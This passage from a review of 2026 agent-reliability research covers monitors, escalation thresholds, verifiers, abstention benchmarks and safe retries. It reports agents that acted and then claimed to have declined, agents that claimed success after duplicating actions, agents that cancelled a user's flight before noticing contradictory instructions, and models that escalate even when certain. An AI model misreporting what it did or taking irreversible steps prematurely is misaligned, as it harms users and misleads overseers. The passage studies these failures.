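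Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that, in the benchmarks they studied, more than 99.9% of the comparisons behind a pooled AUROC were between runs of different tasks or by different models. When they compared only runs of the same task by the same model, early monitors had AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.55. In their simulations with a fixed token budget, stopping runs early helped only with an AUROC of roughly 0.84 to 0.93. Using predicted difficulty to decide which tasks should get more attempts worked better than stopping runs early.

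### Errors that agents fix by themselves

Interrupting also helps little if the agent is about to correct its own mistake. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,403 errors in recordings of agents using websites and desktop programs. The agents recovered from 725 of them without help, typically within two or three steps. In one run, an agent looking for flights typed "SEA" into the browser's address bar instead of the departure field, noticed the problem on the next step and returned to the airline's site.

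Duan and colleagues trained a system to predict, from the steps leading up to an error, whether the agent would recover without help. When it predicted that an error would last, it was right about 70% of the time, and it caught between 59% and 75% of lasting errors, depending on the model. They didn't test any interventions, so interrupting the agent might not fix some of the errors the system flagged.

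Another option is to let the agent finish and then decide whether to start again. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, asked research agents for their confidence at every step of long web searches and hard exam questions. Confidence at the end predicted success with an average AUROC of 0.85, but halfway through, none of the signals they tried exceeded 0.60. Agents often drop one line of search for another, so low confidence midway may concern an idea the agent is about to abandon.

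Li and colleagues compared two ways of using an agent's confidence. One made the agent stop and reflect whenever its confidence dropped, and the other restarted the whole task if its final confidence was below 90%. For a similar number of steps, restarting was more accurate with both models and on all three benchmarks. Confidence midway through a task was more informative when agents typed commands into a terminal, with AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.78. The researchers suggest that this is because agents change direction less when their actions alter files. All these figures pool different tasks, so some of the predictive power may again come from differences in task difficulty.

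Designers can also limit how often a monitor interrupts by mistake. *Learn then Bet* (2026) gives the monitor an error budget that trades off false interruptions against missed failures. Designers still have to find out whether a correct interruption leads to a recovery.

### When to hand over a decision

Escalating doesn't risk disrupting the agent, but it takes someone's time. Stated in terms of errors, the rule that DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju derived is to escalate when the chance of an error times its cost exceeds the cost of a review.

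Suppose an error costs 50, a review costs 5 and the agent has a 20% chance of being wrong. Acting has an expected cost of 10, so escalating for review is better. If a retry costs 1 and leaves a chance of error e, retrying and then acting has an expected cost of 1 + 50e, which is below 5 only if e is below 8%. Retrying is therefore better than escalating only if it removes more than 60% of the original risk, so the agent needs to forecast how much a retry will reduce that risk.

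The agent can also wait for the result of the retry before deciding whether to act or escalate. Suppose the chance of error is 2% after 60% of retries, perhaps because both attempts agree, and still 20% after the rest. The average is 9.2%, which is too high for the agent to act every time. But if it acts in the first case and escalates in the second, the expected cost is 1 + 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 5 = 3.6, less than that of escalating immediately. So a retry can be worthwhile for the information it provides, if the agent can tell the two cases apart.

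The rule assumes that the reviewer is always right. If reviewers make the same costly mistake 3% of the time, the expected cost of escalating is 6.5, and retrying is better whenever it brings the chance of error below 11%.

### Where models draw the line

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models on decisions such as whether a hotel guest would cancel, whether a lender would approve a loan and whether readers would find a comment toxic. Each model made a prediction, then either acted on it or escalated. The researchers included a simple prediction rule and its accuracy in the prompt so that this choice would not depend on the model's estimate of its own ability. They then estimated each model's threshold, the accuracy at which it would escalate half the time.

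| Model | Estimated threshold |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | above 100% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | above 100% |

A threshold above 100% means that, by extrapolation, the model would usually escalate even if it were certain to be right. No threshold in the table is wrong in itself, because these prompts didn't state any costs. But a company that replaced one model with another from the same family could see far more or far fewer escalations, even if it kept the same instructions.

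The models' confidence didn't predict their escalation thresholds either. When the prompt didn't state an accuracy, the models behaved as if they were right 76% to 97% of the time on average, but their actual average accuracy was between 75% and 80%. Mixtral was the most overconfident but still escalated readily. GPT-5-mini was underconfident in most conditions tested, yet had the lowest threshold.

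If the penalty for an error is four times that for a review, the best policy is to escalate when accuracy is below 75%. Qwen3.5-9B followed this policy in 62.0% of cases by default and 63.9% when told the penalties, but in 78.8% when it also reasoned at length. GPT-5-mini improved at both steps, from 64.7% to 75.8% and then to 87.1%.

Fine-tuning did better still. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples of reading the accuracy from the prompt, calculating the expected cost of an error and comparing it with the cost of a review. The model then chose correctly almost 100% of the time, including on film preferences, which were not in its training data.

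This shows that a model can learn to apply the rule when given the probability, but the fine-tuned model still couldn't judge its own accuracy. Without the stated accuracy, it made up a figure, usually between 75% and 85%, and about 84% of its decisions were right. That result overstates its ability, because at extreme costs almost any estimate leads to the right choice. When an error cost four times as much as a review, only 48% to 68% of its decisions were right.

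### Wrong answers that never get passed on

In many systems, a cheap model answers every question and a verifier sends the answers it rejects to a stronger model. Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, measured how many wrong answers such verifiers accept. They used mathematics problems with known solutions and hid the solutions from the verifier.

On grade-school problems, GPT-4o mini accepted 12% of the wrong answers from a model with 0.5 billion parameters, but 55% of those from a model with 14 billion. Larger models seem to make more convincing mistakes. They also make fewer mistakes, so accepting a larger share of them doesn't necessarily mean that more wrong answers reach users.

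A stronger verifier catches more errors. On harder problems, where a 7-billion-parameter model was wrong 39% of the time, GPT-4o mini accepted 42% of that model's wrong answers and GPT-4.1 only about 5%. Switching from GPT-4o mini to GPT-4.1 would cut the share of all questions with an undetected wrong answer from about 16% to 2%. But GPT-4.1 escalated 46% of the questions, which removed much of the saving from using a cheap model. Most of the expense came from giving hard problems to a model that often gets them wrong, since even a perfect verifier would have escalated 39%. Rajput and colleagues blame the verifier for rejecting right answers, but that explains only a small part of the expense.

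Rajput and colleagues then fine-tuned a cheap model on the stronger model's answers to escalated questions, hoping it would need to escalate less, but it got worse. The verifier's estimate of the share of wrong answers reaching users stayed at about 3%, while the true share ranged from 14% to 32%. This comes from a single training run, so another run may not follow the same pattern, but the gap between the estimated and true shares is too large to dismiss.

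The accepted errors also create a selective labels problem for forecasts about retrying, because wrong answers in the blind spot never get a second attempt. Rajput and colleagues recommend regularly checking a small random sample against correct answers, and a harness could also retry the same sample.

### Declining to act

Sometimes an agent should not attempt a task, because the request is contradictory or a necessary tool is broken. In *AGENTABSTAIN*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks in simulated environments. The tasks in each pair differed in one detail, so that the agent should act in one and refuse or ask for clarification in the other. An agent that always acts or always refuses therefore can't get both tasks in a pair right.

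On average, the models passed 80.6% of the tasks where they should have acted and 59.1% of those where they should have abstained. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best on the paired tasks, both acting and abstaining correctly in 59.5% of pairs. Claude Opus 4.7 was close behind at 59.4% and was the only model that did better at abstaining (79.0%) than at acting (76.5%). Within each model, success on the acting half of a pair had almost no correlation with success on the abstaining half.

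The order of an agent's actions can matter as much as its final judgement. One user asked an agent to cancel a flight and rebook a window seat on the next departure. Seven models cancelled the flight before noticing that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other, which left the user with no flight. In 2.6% of the runs where agents should have abstained, they acted and then told the user they had declined.

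In a further 17.8% of these runs, the agent neither took the forbidden action nor clearly refused. Liu and colleagues count these runs as failures because the user doesn't learn that anything is wrong. That is reasonable, but it means the 59.1% figure understates how often agents held back.

Agents were no more likely to abstain correctly in tasks that involved an action, such as sending money or deleting a file (58.5%), than in tasks that only asked for information (61.8%). When the reason to stop appeared during the task, 74% of failures occurred after the agent had received the tool result that showed it should stop. This doesn't prove that the agents understood the result, and the same caveat applies to the coding agents that had enough evidence to ask for help.

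Broken tools were among the easier cases for some models. On tasks they could do with a working tool, GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 always abstained when the tool was broken, but DeepSeek V3.2 did so only 31% of the time. A designer could prevent some of these failures with an enforced stopping rule like the one that helped the search agents.

### Repeating an action that may already have happened

When a tool call times out, an agent must make sure a retry is safe before considering whether it will help. Suppose the agent asks a service to publish a software release, gets no reply, looks for the release and finds nothing. The request may have failed, it may still be running, or it may have succeeded but the release isn't visible yet. In the *RetryBench* experiments, Liu and colleagues score the agent's choice against all three possibilities. The table shows how many releases would result.

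| What the agent does next | Request failed | Request still running | Release exists but isn't visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retries with the original idempotency key | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Retries with no key or a different key | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Doesn't retry | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Only the retry with the original key produces exactly one release in every case. If an agent retries without this key or proof that the first request failed, Liu and colleagues count the decision as unsupported, even if it happens to produce exactly one release. They judge the decision by what the agent could have known at the time.

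Small changes in wording affected whether one model made the safe choice. When the prompt explained how keys worked and supplied the original key, GPT-5.6 Luna used it correctly in all 40 trials. When the prompt also listed a useless second key as a "candidate recovery key", Luna made the safe retry in only 10 trials, used the wrong key in 11 and left the problem unresolved in 19. When the prompt called the same second key an "alternative key string", Luna made the safe retry in 39. Two other GPT-5.6 models made the safe choice every time. The tests covered four artificial tasks with a single decision each, and the models couldn't reason before answering.

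Longer episodes better show how often agents duplicate actions. In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) told agents to carry out an action exactly once, but the confirmation never reached them. When an immediate check showed what had happened, leading models repeated a completed action in only 0.5% of cases. When the first request was still in progress, the same models duplicated the action in 56% of episodes. Waiting longer before retrying solves the problem only if there is a known limit on how long a request can take.

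Offering an idempotency key for every action cut the share of duplicates from 28% to 4%. A small program that attached keys automatically worked unchanged in different harnesses. Using keys is more dependable than asking a model to judge whether a request went through, especially since agents reported success in 90% of episodes where they had duplicated an action.
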